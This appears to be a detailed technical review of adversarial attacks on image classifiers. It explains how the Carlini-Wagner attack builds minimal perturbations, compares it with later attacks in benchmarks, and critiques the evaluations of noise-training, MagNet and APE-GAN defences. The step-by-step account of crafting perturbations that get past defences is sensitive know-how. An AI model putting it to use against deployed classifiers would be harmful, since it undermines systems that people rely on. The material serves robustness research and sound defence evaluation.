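A second argument in the paper makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that when a share μ of an image's noisy versions are errors (with μ below one half), at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The theorem applies to images that already contain noise, but an attacker usually starts from a clean image, for which the link still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

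Training on noise did not bring the error rate on noisy test images near zero either. At σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, a network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images. Test accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25, although training accuracy never fell below 99.4%. The networks learned to handle noise around their training images, but this carried over only partly to new images. For an image with an error rate of 22.5% at σ = 0.15, by the theorem, half the noisy versions lie within 0.11 of an error, while the noise has a length of about 8.3.

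Even excellent accuracy on noisy images would not show whether a model resists adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues calculate that under very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the smallest perturbation that causes an error could exceed a length of 5. Nobody can confirm an error rate that low by sampling.

Noise training can also make a network worse at classifying images with low contrast or fog. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network scored 85.7% and one trained with noise of up to σ = 0.1 scored 19.4%. In the heaviest fog, they scored 76.6% and 38.0%, respectively.

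Random noise does have one advantage as a test because it uses no gradients, so a defence cannot pass by making them misleading. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing. Other researchers had already broken these defences after finding that their gradients misled attackers. None of the defences improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues argue that the inventors would have noticed the problem if they had run this test.

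A network that is robust in a narrow sense can also fail the check. An MNIST network with adversarial training resisted small changes to each pixel but scored 78.2% in noise of σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel into plain black or white, which breaks the assumption of a flat boundary. A noise-trained network will do well in noise because of its training, so the check provides little information about the combined defence of Zantedeschi and colleagues. It would be more informative for a network with the cap alone.

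### Noise-trained networks in recent tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that training with moderate noise makes networks more robust to random noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, adding noise to just 5% of the training images substantially lowered the loss on noisy test images. Training with σ = 0.1 or 0.3 gave the best balance between performance on noisy and clean images, while σ = 0.5 was too strong. These results do not measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

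*PRBench* covers both. Zhang and colleagues trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with a 20-step form of the Carlini-Wagner attack and with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that need no manual tuning. All figures are percentages, and those for random noise are calculated only on images that the network classifies correctly when clean.

| Training | Clean images | Random uniform noise | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
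|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 49.18 | 46.34 |

Noise training more than halved the errors on noisy images and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but accuracy under attack was near zero. Transformers, a newer type of network, gave the same result. The largest transformer trained on noise had an accuracy of 98.04% on clean images, 1.17% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and zero under AutoAttack.

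The noise in this table was uniform and fairly weak, at most about 8/255 per pixel. Its standard deviation was 0.018, compared with the 0.05 that Zantedeschi and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on Gaussian noise, but the comparison they report for it uses only random noise. In that comparison, it easily beat ordinary training but lost to adversarial training, scoring 70.5% against 91.5% at the highest noise level. Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian noise training moderately improved resistance to attack. Both findings can hold, because a boundary may move outwards but stay within the attacker's limit, leaving robust accuracy at zero.

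One method in *PRBench* draws 20 random perturbations per image and trains mainly on those with the highest loss. Its accuracy was 33.45% under a 20-step projected gradient attack, which seemed a large improvement, but 0.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which found errors that the first attack had missed. Even the worst of 20 random perturbations is far less damaging than the worst possible one.

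*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticises adversarial training as overly conservative and argues for resistance to most perturbations instead of all of them, with a smaller loss of accuracy. That is a reasonable aim for a camera with a noisy sensor. But Zantedeschi and colleagues were defending against an attacker who chooses the perturbation and can exploit even rare errors.

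*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for Gaussian augmentation, tested on small pictures of clothing with AutoPGD, a self-adjusting form of projected gradient descent. The network also had bounded activations, because it used tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. Without noise, its accuracy fell to zero under strong attack despite these bounds. With noise of σ = 0.45 on the input, it withstood low and moderate attack strengths about as well as networks with noise tailored to their inner layers.

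That experiment, however, kept adding noise during testing. This makes it a different defence, closer to randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies. It also complicates the attack, since the gradient changes with every draw of the noise. Unless the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, the attack follows a partly random direction, and the measured accuracy may be higher than it would be under a better attack.

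## How the Carlini-Wagner attack finds small perturbations

Random noise seldom carries an image across a nearby decision boundary, but an attacker who can compute gradients can search for the shortest way across. The Carlini-Wagner attack treats this search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label t, it looks for the perturbation δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₂, subject to C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

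where C(x) is the label that the network gives to x. Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the problem in this form. They replaced it with an easier one, which adds the squared distance to a loss for the target label, and gave that to a standard solver. Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but changed the loss, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixels in range. In a talk about the attack, Carlini and Wagner named two ideas behind it: gradient descent trains networks very well, so it should also be good at breaking them, and the choice of loss matters.

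### A penalty in place of a condition

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the condition C(x + δ) = t does not have one. The label is either t or something else, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves it as it was. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a function f that is zero or negative when the network outputs t and positive otherwise, and minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the cost of changing the image, and the second is the cost of not having reached the target label. The constant c, a positive number, sets how much the second counts relative to the first. Their choice for f is

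f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, f falls to zero when the two logits are equal and stays there if the target's logit rises further. Beyond that point only the distance term is left, and minimising it moves the image back towards the original. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ.

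### An example with two pixels

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its images have two pixels. The correct class leads by 1, and the gradient of the target's logit minus the correct one's is (3, 4) everywhere. Ignoring the pixel limits, and with κ = 0,

f(x + δ) = max(1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0)

The gap closes fastest along the gradient, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A perturbation of length r in that direction closes 5r of the gap, so the total cost is

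r² + c · max(1 − 5r, 0)

While the gap is open, the slope of this objective is 2r − 5c, which is zero at r = 2.5c. The gap closes at r = 0.2, and a longer perturbation increases the objective. The perturbation that minimises the objective therefore has a length of 2.5c or 0.2, whichever is smaller.

| c | Length of perturbation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
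| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The smallest c that reaches the boundary is 0.08, which produces the perturbation (0.12, 0.16). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the exact perturbation for a linear classifier as the gap divided by the squared length of the gradient, times the gradient. Here that is (3, 4)/25, which matches.

Setting κ = 1 would double the length to 0.4, because the target would have to go from trailing by 1 to leading by 1. The extra confidence is useful in a transfer attack. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, built adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, the defence they had built the attack to test, they needed κ = 40.

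### Searching for the constant

The right c differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search. It runs the whole minimisation with one value of c, then raises c if the result does not have the target label and lowers c if it does. In the two-pixel example, a search between 0 and 1 would succeed at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, fail at 0.0625, succeed at 0.094 and fail at 0.078, closing in on 0.08.

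In that example a large c does no harm, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes. If c is large, distance has almost no effect on the first steps, which follow the direction that lowers f fastest at the starting image. That direction may lead to a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the smallest that any c produced, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

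To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam. Adam is a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of recent slopes and gives each variable its own step size. Plain gradient descent and a version with momentum found equally good perturbations but needed more steps. Adam reached 95% of its final result within the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so most of the 10,000 steps were a precaution.

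### Keeping the result a real image

An optimiser may push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Clipping the pixel back after each step can disturb optimisers such as Adam, which carry information over from earlier steps. Putting the clipping inside the objective avoids this but creates flat spots: once a pixel is far outside the range, its slope is zero and nothing brings it back. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w for each pixel, with

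xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, which is mid-grey, and a w of 2 gives 0.98.

The substitution makes very dark and very bright pixels change slowly as w changes. A pixel with value v has a slope of 2v(1 − v) with respect to w, which is 0.5 at mid-grey, 0.02 at v = 0.99, and zero at pure black or white. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, where w would be infinite, so the attack rescales the pixel values slightly to keep w finite.

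The tanh substitution is convenient, but the attack finds perturbations about as small when it clips after each step instead. With the logit loss above and random targets, the average distance on MNIST was 3.47 with the substitution, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the attack can restart from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

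An image file stores whole grey levels from 0 to 255, but the optimiser works with continuous values, so the attack rounds each pixel value to the nearest level. Rounding matters more when the perturbation is small. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves pixel values by about 25 levels, so a rounding change of at most half a level rarely affects the outcome. A CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 length of 0.33, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 1.5 levels. If rounding spoils an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repair it by changing one pixel at a time to another valid value, and they report that this repair never failed. Their success rates count only images that still fool the network after rounding.

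### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on 1,000 random MNIST cases. These are the results for random targets with the tanh substitution:

| Loss f | Mean L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂: target's shortfall in probability behind the leading other class | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 | 44% |
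| f₄: target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆: target's shortfall in logits behind the leading other class | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 | 100% |

The means include only successful attacks, so f₂'s low mean comes from the easier 44% of cases. For the hardest target of each image, f₂ succeeded only 18% of the time, while f₆ still succeeded every time. The attack uses f₆, with κ added.

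The probability losses do badly because the softmax is nearly flat where the network is confident. If the correct class in the two-pixel example leads by 10 instead of 1, the boundary is at a distance of 2 and the target's probability p starts at about 0.0045%. The slope of p per unit of logit difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.000045 at the original image and 0.25 at the boundary, about 5,500 times as steep.

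With the logit loss, c = 0.8 is enough to reach the boundary. With f₄, a descent in small steps stalls close to the original image unless c exceeds about 650. With c that large, the gradient of the loss term is about 200 times as large as that of the distance term once the image reaches the boundary, so distance has almost no effect on the attack's steps. No fixed c works well for f₄ at both the start and the end of the descent. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the average c for f₄ was about a million.

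Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there. The cross-entropy for the target is −log p, and the logarithm cancels the flatness of p. In the example, its slope per unit of logit difference is almost exactly 1 at the original image and 0.5 at the boundary. With two classes, f₇ differs from this cross-entropy only by a constant, and f₇ did nearly as well as f₆. Flatness does affect an untargeted attack that raises the cross-entropy of the correct label, because the slope of that cross-entropy is proportional to the small probability that the network gives to the other classes.

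Two of the published formulas also seem to contain errors. Minimising f₁ as printed would drive the image away from the target, and f₅ as printed takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. This makes it hard to say why f₁ led to distances 25% longer than f₆ did. The experiment is good evidence for avoiding losses built directly on probabilities, but weaker evidence for avoiding cross-entropy.

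### Versions for the other two distances

The L0 version tries to change as few pixels as possible. The number of changed pixels has no useful slope, so this version runs the L2 attack repeatedly and freezes pixels that contribute little:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free, which gives a perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of f at the altered image, and multiply it by δ pixel by pixel. The product gᵢδᵢ estimates how much pixel i helped to lower f.
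3. Restore the pixel that helped least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of its gradient, is simpler but left 1.5 times as many pixels changed. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them.

The L∞ version limits the largest change to any pixel. Minimising that largest change directly works poorly. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty acts only on the first, so the next step may shrink the first and enlarge the second, and the optimiser swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ:

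c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all changes are below the threshold, the attack multiplies the threshold by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. The attack stops when it can no longer bring every change under the threshold. Both versions start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to test against the L2 version first, reasoning that a defence that stops it will also stop the other two. But Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a network that resists changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. They recommend measuring robustness separately for each distance.

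### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner ran all three versions of their attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With random targets, the L2 attack succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The distances were larger for the undefended networks in their later test of the combined defence, so a defended network should be compared with an undefended one from the same experiment.

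Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool. Because DeepFool accepts any wrong label, they used their attack's result for the easiest wrong class of each image. Their mean distance was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. On Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, the distances were 0.32 and 0.91. On MNIST, their L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average for random targets, while the better variant of the saliency-map attack changed 45.

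The L∞ comparison included FGSM and an iterative version of it that takes many small steps:

| Attack in L∞, random targets | MNIST distance | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 100% | 0.013 | 100% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 100% | 0.014 | 100% |
| FGSM | 0.26 | 42% | 0.029 | 51% |

FGSM failed in about half the cases even though Carlini and Wagner let it use any step size, and its mean distances include only the successful attacks. A single straight line from the image often misses the region of one particular label but rarely misses the regions of all the wrong labels. When any wrong label was acceptable, FGSM succeeded on all MNIST images and 99% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it succeeded with random targets 2% of the time.

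Most of the difference comes from taking many steps, since the iterative version also succeeded every time, at distances only slightly larger than the new attack's. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, the iterative version did better, with a mean distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092. This result contradicts Carlini and Wagner's claim that they find closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every distance and dataset. Their advantage in L2 and L0 is much larger.

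### Cost, gradients and the missing lower bound

Twenty rounds of 10,000 steps make 200,000 steps for one image and one target, before any restarts. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, whereas FGSM needs only one of each in total. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but no run took more than a few minutes, and a graphics processor can attack hundreds of images at once. An attacker with one image in mind can easily accept this running time, but it matters to a researcher who wants to test many networks on thousands of images or generate adversarial examples during training.

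The attack also depends on the gradient of f. If f is flat around the original image, as it can be in a network with bounded ReLUs, both terms of the objective have zero gradient at δ = 0, and the optimiser does not move. Random starting points may get the attack out of the flat region, but they are not guaranteed to. Using logits removes only the flatness that the softmax adds, so flat or erratic earlier layers remain a problem.

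Like any attack, this one gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the two-pixel example, we can prove geometrically that 0.2 is the minimum distance, but in a deep network a closer adversarial example may exist in a direction that no run explored.

### Faster attacks that came later

Much of the attack's computation goes into the search for c, because every new value requires another full run. Several later attacks avoid this search. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) moves the image along the gradient, rescales the perturbation to a chosen length, and then reduces that length if the image fools the network or increases it if not. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), extends the idea to other distances. The paper reports that FMN converges in far fewer steps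 than the Carlini-Wagner attack because it has no trade-off between distance and misclassification to tune. In the two-pixel example, dividing the gap of 1 by the gradient's length of 5 immediately gives the correct perturbation length of 0.2.

Two other attacks, the augmented Lagrangian method (ALMA) and primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), keep the penalty but adjust its weight during a single run. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) instead generalised the earlier DeepFool attack, with the aim of approaching the accuracy of the computationally intensive attacks with less computation.

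*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, whereas new attacks are usually evaluated in comparisons designed by their inventors. Each implementation was allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. To score an attack, *AttackBench* plotted how robust accuracy falls as the permitted perturbation grows, and compared this curve with one built from the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each image. A score of 100% means the two curves coincide.

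The table gives the L2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it shows the highest and lowest scores among five software libraries. APGD stands for AutoPGD.

| Network | Best attack | Carlini-Wagner, highest | Carlini-Wagner, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 (ALMA and APGD) | 96.0 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 (DDN) | 60.3 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.0 (DDN) | 95.2 | 44.8 |
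| Defence that obscures gradients | 95.8 (APGD) | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 98.4 (ALMA) | 95.5 | 68.8 |

On the undefended network, the good implementations score about three points below the leader. The gap is much wider on the certified defence and the defence that obscures gradients. Averaged over the five networks, the best single implementation scores about 82% and DDN scores 93%.

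The limit of 2,000 queries puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage. It allows about 1,000 steps, or 0.5% of the 200,000 in the original experiments, and Cinà and colleagues had to fit the search for c into those steps. Their scores measure how much an attack achieves with limited computation, which is the realistic case for most researchers, but the Carlini-Wagner attack might catch up if it ran for longer.

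Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack's success rate on the network that obscures gradients ranged from 36.9% to 99.3%, depending on the library. About a third of the images seem to have been misclassified already, since a faulty implementation of another attack scored 34.5% without altering anything. The weakest version, from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, therefore fooled the network on hardly any image that it had classified correctly. This version also used about three backward passes for every forward pass, which exhausted its budget sooner. A defender who picked it would have measured much more robustness than one who picked another version of the same attack.

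The L∞ version did even worse. Cinà and colleagues list it among the five worst L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 62.5%, about the same as FGSM's 62.9%. Its weakest implementation took about 2,300 seconds, compared with 8 for FGSM.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was no longer among the candidates by July 2026, when Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-perturbation attacks. Their seven candidates included DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD and a version of APGD that searches for the smallest perturbation. An algorithm divided a fixed number of queries among the attacks, choosing at each stage the addition that improved the score most per query. The researchers built the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

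For L2, the algorithm chose PDGD, ALMA and APGD, and gave PDGD about half of the 12,000 queries in the largest budget. It left out DDN and FMN, so an attack that does well alone may add little to a combination. With 4,000 queries, the combination already matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks. The study does not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the direct evidence that other attacks outperform it still comes from the 2024 comparison. Scionis and colleagues measure how close an attack comes to the best known result because nobody knows the true minimum.

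The loss function has lasted better than the rest of the 2016 design. According to Cinà and colleagues, most current attacks use one of three losses: cross-entropy, the difference of logits that Carlini and Wagner introduced, or a rescaled version of that difference.

Researchers also still use the complete attack as a test. Fox and colleagues describe it as more powerful than FGSM, though it needs more computation, and often the stronger benchmark for a defence. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies the L2 version and a one-step attack to a network that locates test objects in CT scans.

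## The combined defence under weak and strong attacks

Zantedeschi and colleagues published only transfer results for the Carlini-Wagner attack. They built the adversarial examples on another, undefended network and counted how many also fooled the defended one. Their white-box figures come from FGSM and a randomised version of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran their attack on the defended network itself and measured a much smaller benefit from the defence.

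### The proposers' white-box tests

In the first test, Zantedeschi and colleagues fixed the step size in advance. They attacked a plain convolutional network under each of several defences, with ε between 0.1 and 1, and computed the gradients on the defended network. The randomised attack first adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 to the image, then uses the rest of the allowed perturbation for an FGSM step. They included it because a random first step was known to get past adversarial training, which can make the shape of the loss misleading near the original image.

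Noise training, virtual adversarial training and feature squeezing worked best on MNIST. Zantedeschi and colleagues gave most weight to steps below 0.3 because larger ones are easy to notice. In that range, virtual adversarial training did worse than the other two.

The second test increased the FGSM perturbation little by little until the label changed. It produced two measures. One, which they call robustness, is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, averaged over images. The other is the L2 distance from each altered image to the nearest training image, also averaged. These are the MNIST results:

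| Network | Robustness | Distance to training set | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.202 | 3.90 | 52.07 |
| Gaussian noise, bounded ReLU | 0.471 | 9.31 | 69.56 |
| Gaussian noise, ReLU | 0.440 | 10.36 | 73.96 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.308 | 6.64 | 73.32 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 0.226 | 4.33 | 56.44 |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 3.18 | 37.06 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.143 | 3.01 | 35.61 |

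By both measures, the full defence more than doubled the change that FGSM needed, and the other defences did much worse. Nearly all of the gain came from the Gaussian noise training. Bounding the activations as well raised robustness by another 7% but lowered the other two figures.

The accuracy column suggests a problem with the attack. A search that continues until the label changes should leave almost no image correctly classified, yet the undefended network still got 52% right. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier experiments, FGSM with a freely chosen step size always fooled an undefended MNIST network when any wrong label counted as success. Here the search apparently failed on about half the images. The definition of robustness does not specify how to count these failures in the average. If they were left out, 0.202 is the average over about 48% of the images and 0.471 is the average over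 only about 30%, presumably the images that were easier to fool in each case.

The distance to the training set adds little independent support, because it is measured on the same altered images. If FGSM perturbs an image more than necessary, the altered image will usually also be farther from the training images than necessary.

### The transfer tests

For the transfer tests, Zantedeschi and colleagues built adversarial examples on an undefended residual network and tried them on the plain network with each defence. The first version of their paper reported these tests only for MNIST. A revised version added CIFAR-10 and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

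| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, noise only | MNIST, noise and cap | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, noise only | CIFAR-10, noise and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46 | 98.47 | 98.08 | 51.55 | 59.96 | 55.65 |
| Randomised FGSM | 40.70 | 80.25 | 75.50 | 57.22 | 71.93 | 69.43 |
| DeepFool | 92.95 | 97.84 | 98.00 | 77.76 | 76.80 | 74.97 |
| JSMA | 97.95 | 98.96 | 98.88 | 76.85 | 76.45 | 74.73 |
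| Carlini-Wagner | 93.10 | 97.87 | 98.03 | 77.79 | 76.61 | 74.78 |

On MNIST, the undefended network scored 93.10% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the attack had hardly transferred. The full defence scored 98.03% on the same images, removing most of the small number of errors. Only the randomised FGSM did serious damage on MNIST. Noise training nearly doubled the accuracy against it, but feature squeezing did better, with 91.09%.

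The results are less favourable on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network scored two to three percentage points higher than the full defence under DeepFool, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The undefended network's three scores are almost the same, which suggests that the attacks had little effect and that the scores are close to its accuracy on clean images. If so, the defended network was probably a slightly worse classifier even without an attack, although Zantedeschi and colleagues say that their method preserves the original performance on clean images. The other possibility is that the defence made transferred examples more effective, which would be worse for their method.

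The cap did not help much here either. Noise training scored higher without the cap in eight of the ten comparisons, including all five on CIFAR-10.

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017), a talk given on 17 November 2017, Zantedeschi and colleagues described the Carlini-Wagner attack as the "strongest to date", but again reported it only as a transfer attack. The talk also has pictures of the smallest perturbations that FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA needed with and without the defence, so they had evidently run DeepFool and JSMA against the defended network as well, at least for illustration. The talk has no such picture for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

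### Carlini and Wagner's test

Carlini and Wagner ran a white-box test of the defence with that attack the same month. They could not obtain the code, so they rebuilt the defence from the paper's description, with t = 1 and the published noise levels. For each dataset, they trained four networks: one undefended, one with the cap, one with noise, and one with both. They then applied their L2 attack, unmodified, to the first 1,000 test images, with random wrong labels as targets.

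The attack succeeded on every image and every network. These are the mean L2 distances, with the percentage increases worked out from them:

| Network | MNIST | Increase | CIFAR-10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | | 0.56 | |
| Cap only | 2.14 | 5% | 0.58 | 4% |
| Noise only | 2.66 | 30% | 0.66 | 18% |
| Noise and cap | 2.58 | 26% | 0.67 | 20% |

Carlini and Wagner's text mistakenly gives the full defence's increase on MNIST as 30%. Their table shows 26% for the full defence and 30% for noise alone, so the error overstates the defence's effect.

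The 100% success rate matters less than the distances, which are the evidence against the claim by Zantedeschi and colleagues. They had claimed only that the perturbation would be noticeably larger, and an attack with no limit on distance can be expected to fool almost any network eventually. The success rate does indicate that the cap did not leave large regions of near-zero gradient around the images, because the attack would have stalled on some of them.

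Carlini and Wagner note that bounding the activations slightly increases the distance to adversarial examples by itself, but does not help once the network trains on noise. On MNIST the two together did slightly worse than noise alone, and on CIFAR-10 the difference is 0.01. The proposers' own tables are broadly consistent with this. Most of the defence's benefit seems to come from the noise.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

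A typical MNIST digit has an L2 length of about 9, so robustness values of 0.202 and 0.471 correspond to perturbations of about 1.8 and 4.2. On roughly the same scale, Carlini and Wagner found perturbations of 2.04 and 2.58.

For the undefended network, the two results are close. For the defended one, FGSM needed a perturbation over 60% longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack did, even though FGSM had the easier task of producing any wrong label. The comparison is loose because the networks were different and FGSM failed on many images. Still, it suggests that FGSM missed adversarial examples much closer to the original image. On this reading, noise training moved the decision boundaries somewhat farther from the images and made FGSM's single step much worse at locating them.

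Flat regions above the cap can explain only part of that. The network trained with noise and ordinary ReLUs has no such regions, yet its robustness under FGSM more than doubled, from 0.202 to 0.440, while its distance under the stronger attack rose by 30%. A one-step attack can also fail where there are no flat regions, if the slope changes over the step. FGSM is also poorly suited to finding short L2 perturbations.

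The transfer tests went wrong for another reason. An attack that finds very small perturbations stops just beyond the decision boundary of the network it was built on. Another network's boundary is usually in a slightly different place, so examples with smaller perturbations may transfer less well. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM step of 0.1 has an L2 length of up to 5.5, about ten times Carlini and Wagner's mean distance for an undefended network, and FGSM was the attack that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 51.55%.

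The remedy is to raise κ, the required lead in logits. Carlini and Wagner had set it at 20 for reliable transfer between undefended MNIST networks, but Zantedeschi and colleagues used 2.3. Their table therefore shows how the defence performs against a weak transfer attack, so the Carlini-Wagner result in the last row is not strong evidence of robustness.

None of this was unusual for 2017. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, doesn't complain about the defences he attacked before 2018, because the field was "rather immature at that point". Zantedeschi and colleagues had set themselves a harder standard than many, writing that a good defence should withstand the strongest attack achievable in practice, but they didn't report the test this standard called for.

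### MagNet and APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner's paper also covers two defences that leave the classifier unchanged and clean up the image before it is classified. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. It rejects an image if an autoencoder reproduces it badly, and otherwise passes the reproduction to the classifier. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to turn FGSM examples back into the originals, while a second network tries to tell the generator's outputs from clean images.

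MagNet and APE-GAN both had good results against Carlini-Wagner examples built on the undefended classifier. MagNet handled 99.5% of the L2 examples correctly on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. APE-GAN reduced the error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues counted this as a white-box test because the attacker knew everything about the classifier, but the attack ignored the generator in front of it.

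Meng was more careful, and reported that accuracy fell to zero when the attacker knew the autoencoder. Choosing one of eight autoencoders at random brought MagNet's accuracy back to about 81%. That figure follows almost directly from the set-up, because the attacker targeted a single autoencoder, met a different one seven times out of eight, and failed in about 92% of those cases. The result doesn't show how well MagNet resists an attacker who targets many autoencoders at once.

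Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for perturbations that got past all of them at once, and tested these on a MagNet whose parameters the attack had not used. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. For APE-GAN, they only had to include the generator when computing the loss, and the attack succeeded every time. The generator's cleaned-up images were farther from the originals than the adversarial images were, by a ratio of 5.8 to 4.3.

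The distances for the three defences come from separate experiments with different undefended networks:

| Defence | MNIST, before and after | Increase | CIFAR-10, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.64, 2.25 | 37% | 0.30, 0.45 | 50% |
| Noise and cap | 2.04, 2.58 | 26% | 0.56, 0.67 | 20% |
| APE-GAN | 2.04, 2.17 | 6% | 0.43, 0.72 | 67% |

Comparing distances across the rows is misleading. MagNet's 0.45 on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 0.56 of the undefended network in the next row, although MagNet did increase the distance in its own experiment. The increases in Carlini and Wagner's tables range from 6% to 67%, which doesn't support their conclusion that all three defences give the same improvement of around 30%.

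### Objections to the test

Carlini and Wagner attacked their own version of the defence, not the original networks, which is the most obvious objection to their result. Their version differs from the published method in at least one respect. Zantedeschi and colleagues trained on the original images plus ten noisy copies of each, while Carlini and Wagner describe training on noisy images in place of the originals. They do not report their networks' design or accuracy on clean images, or say whether their version reproduced the original FGSM results.

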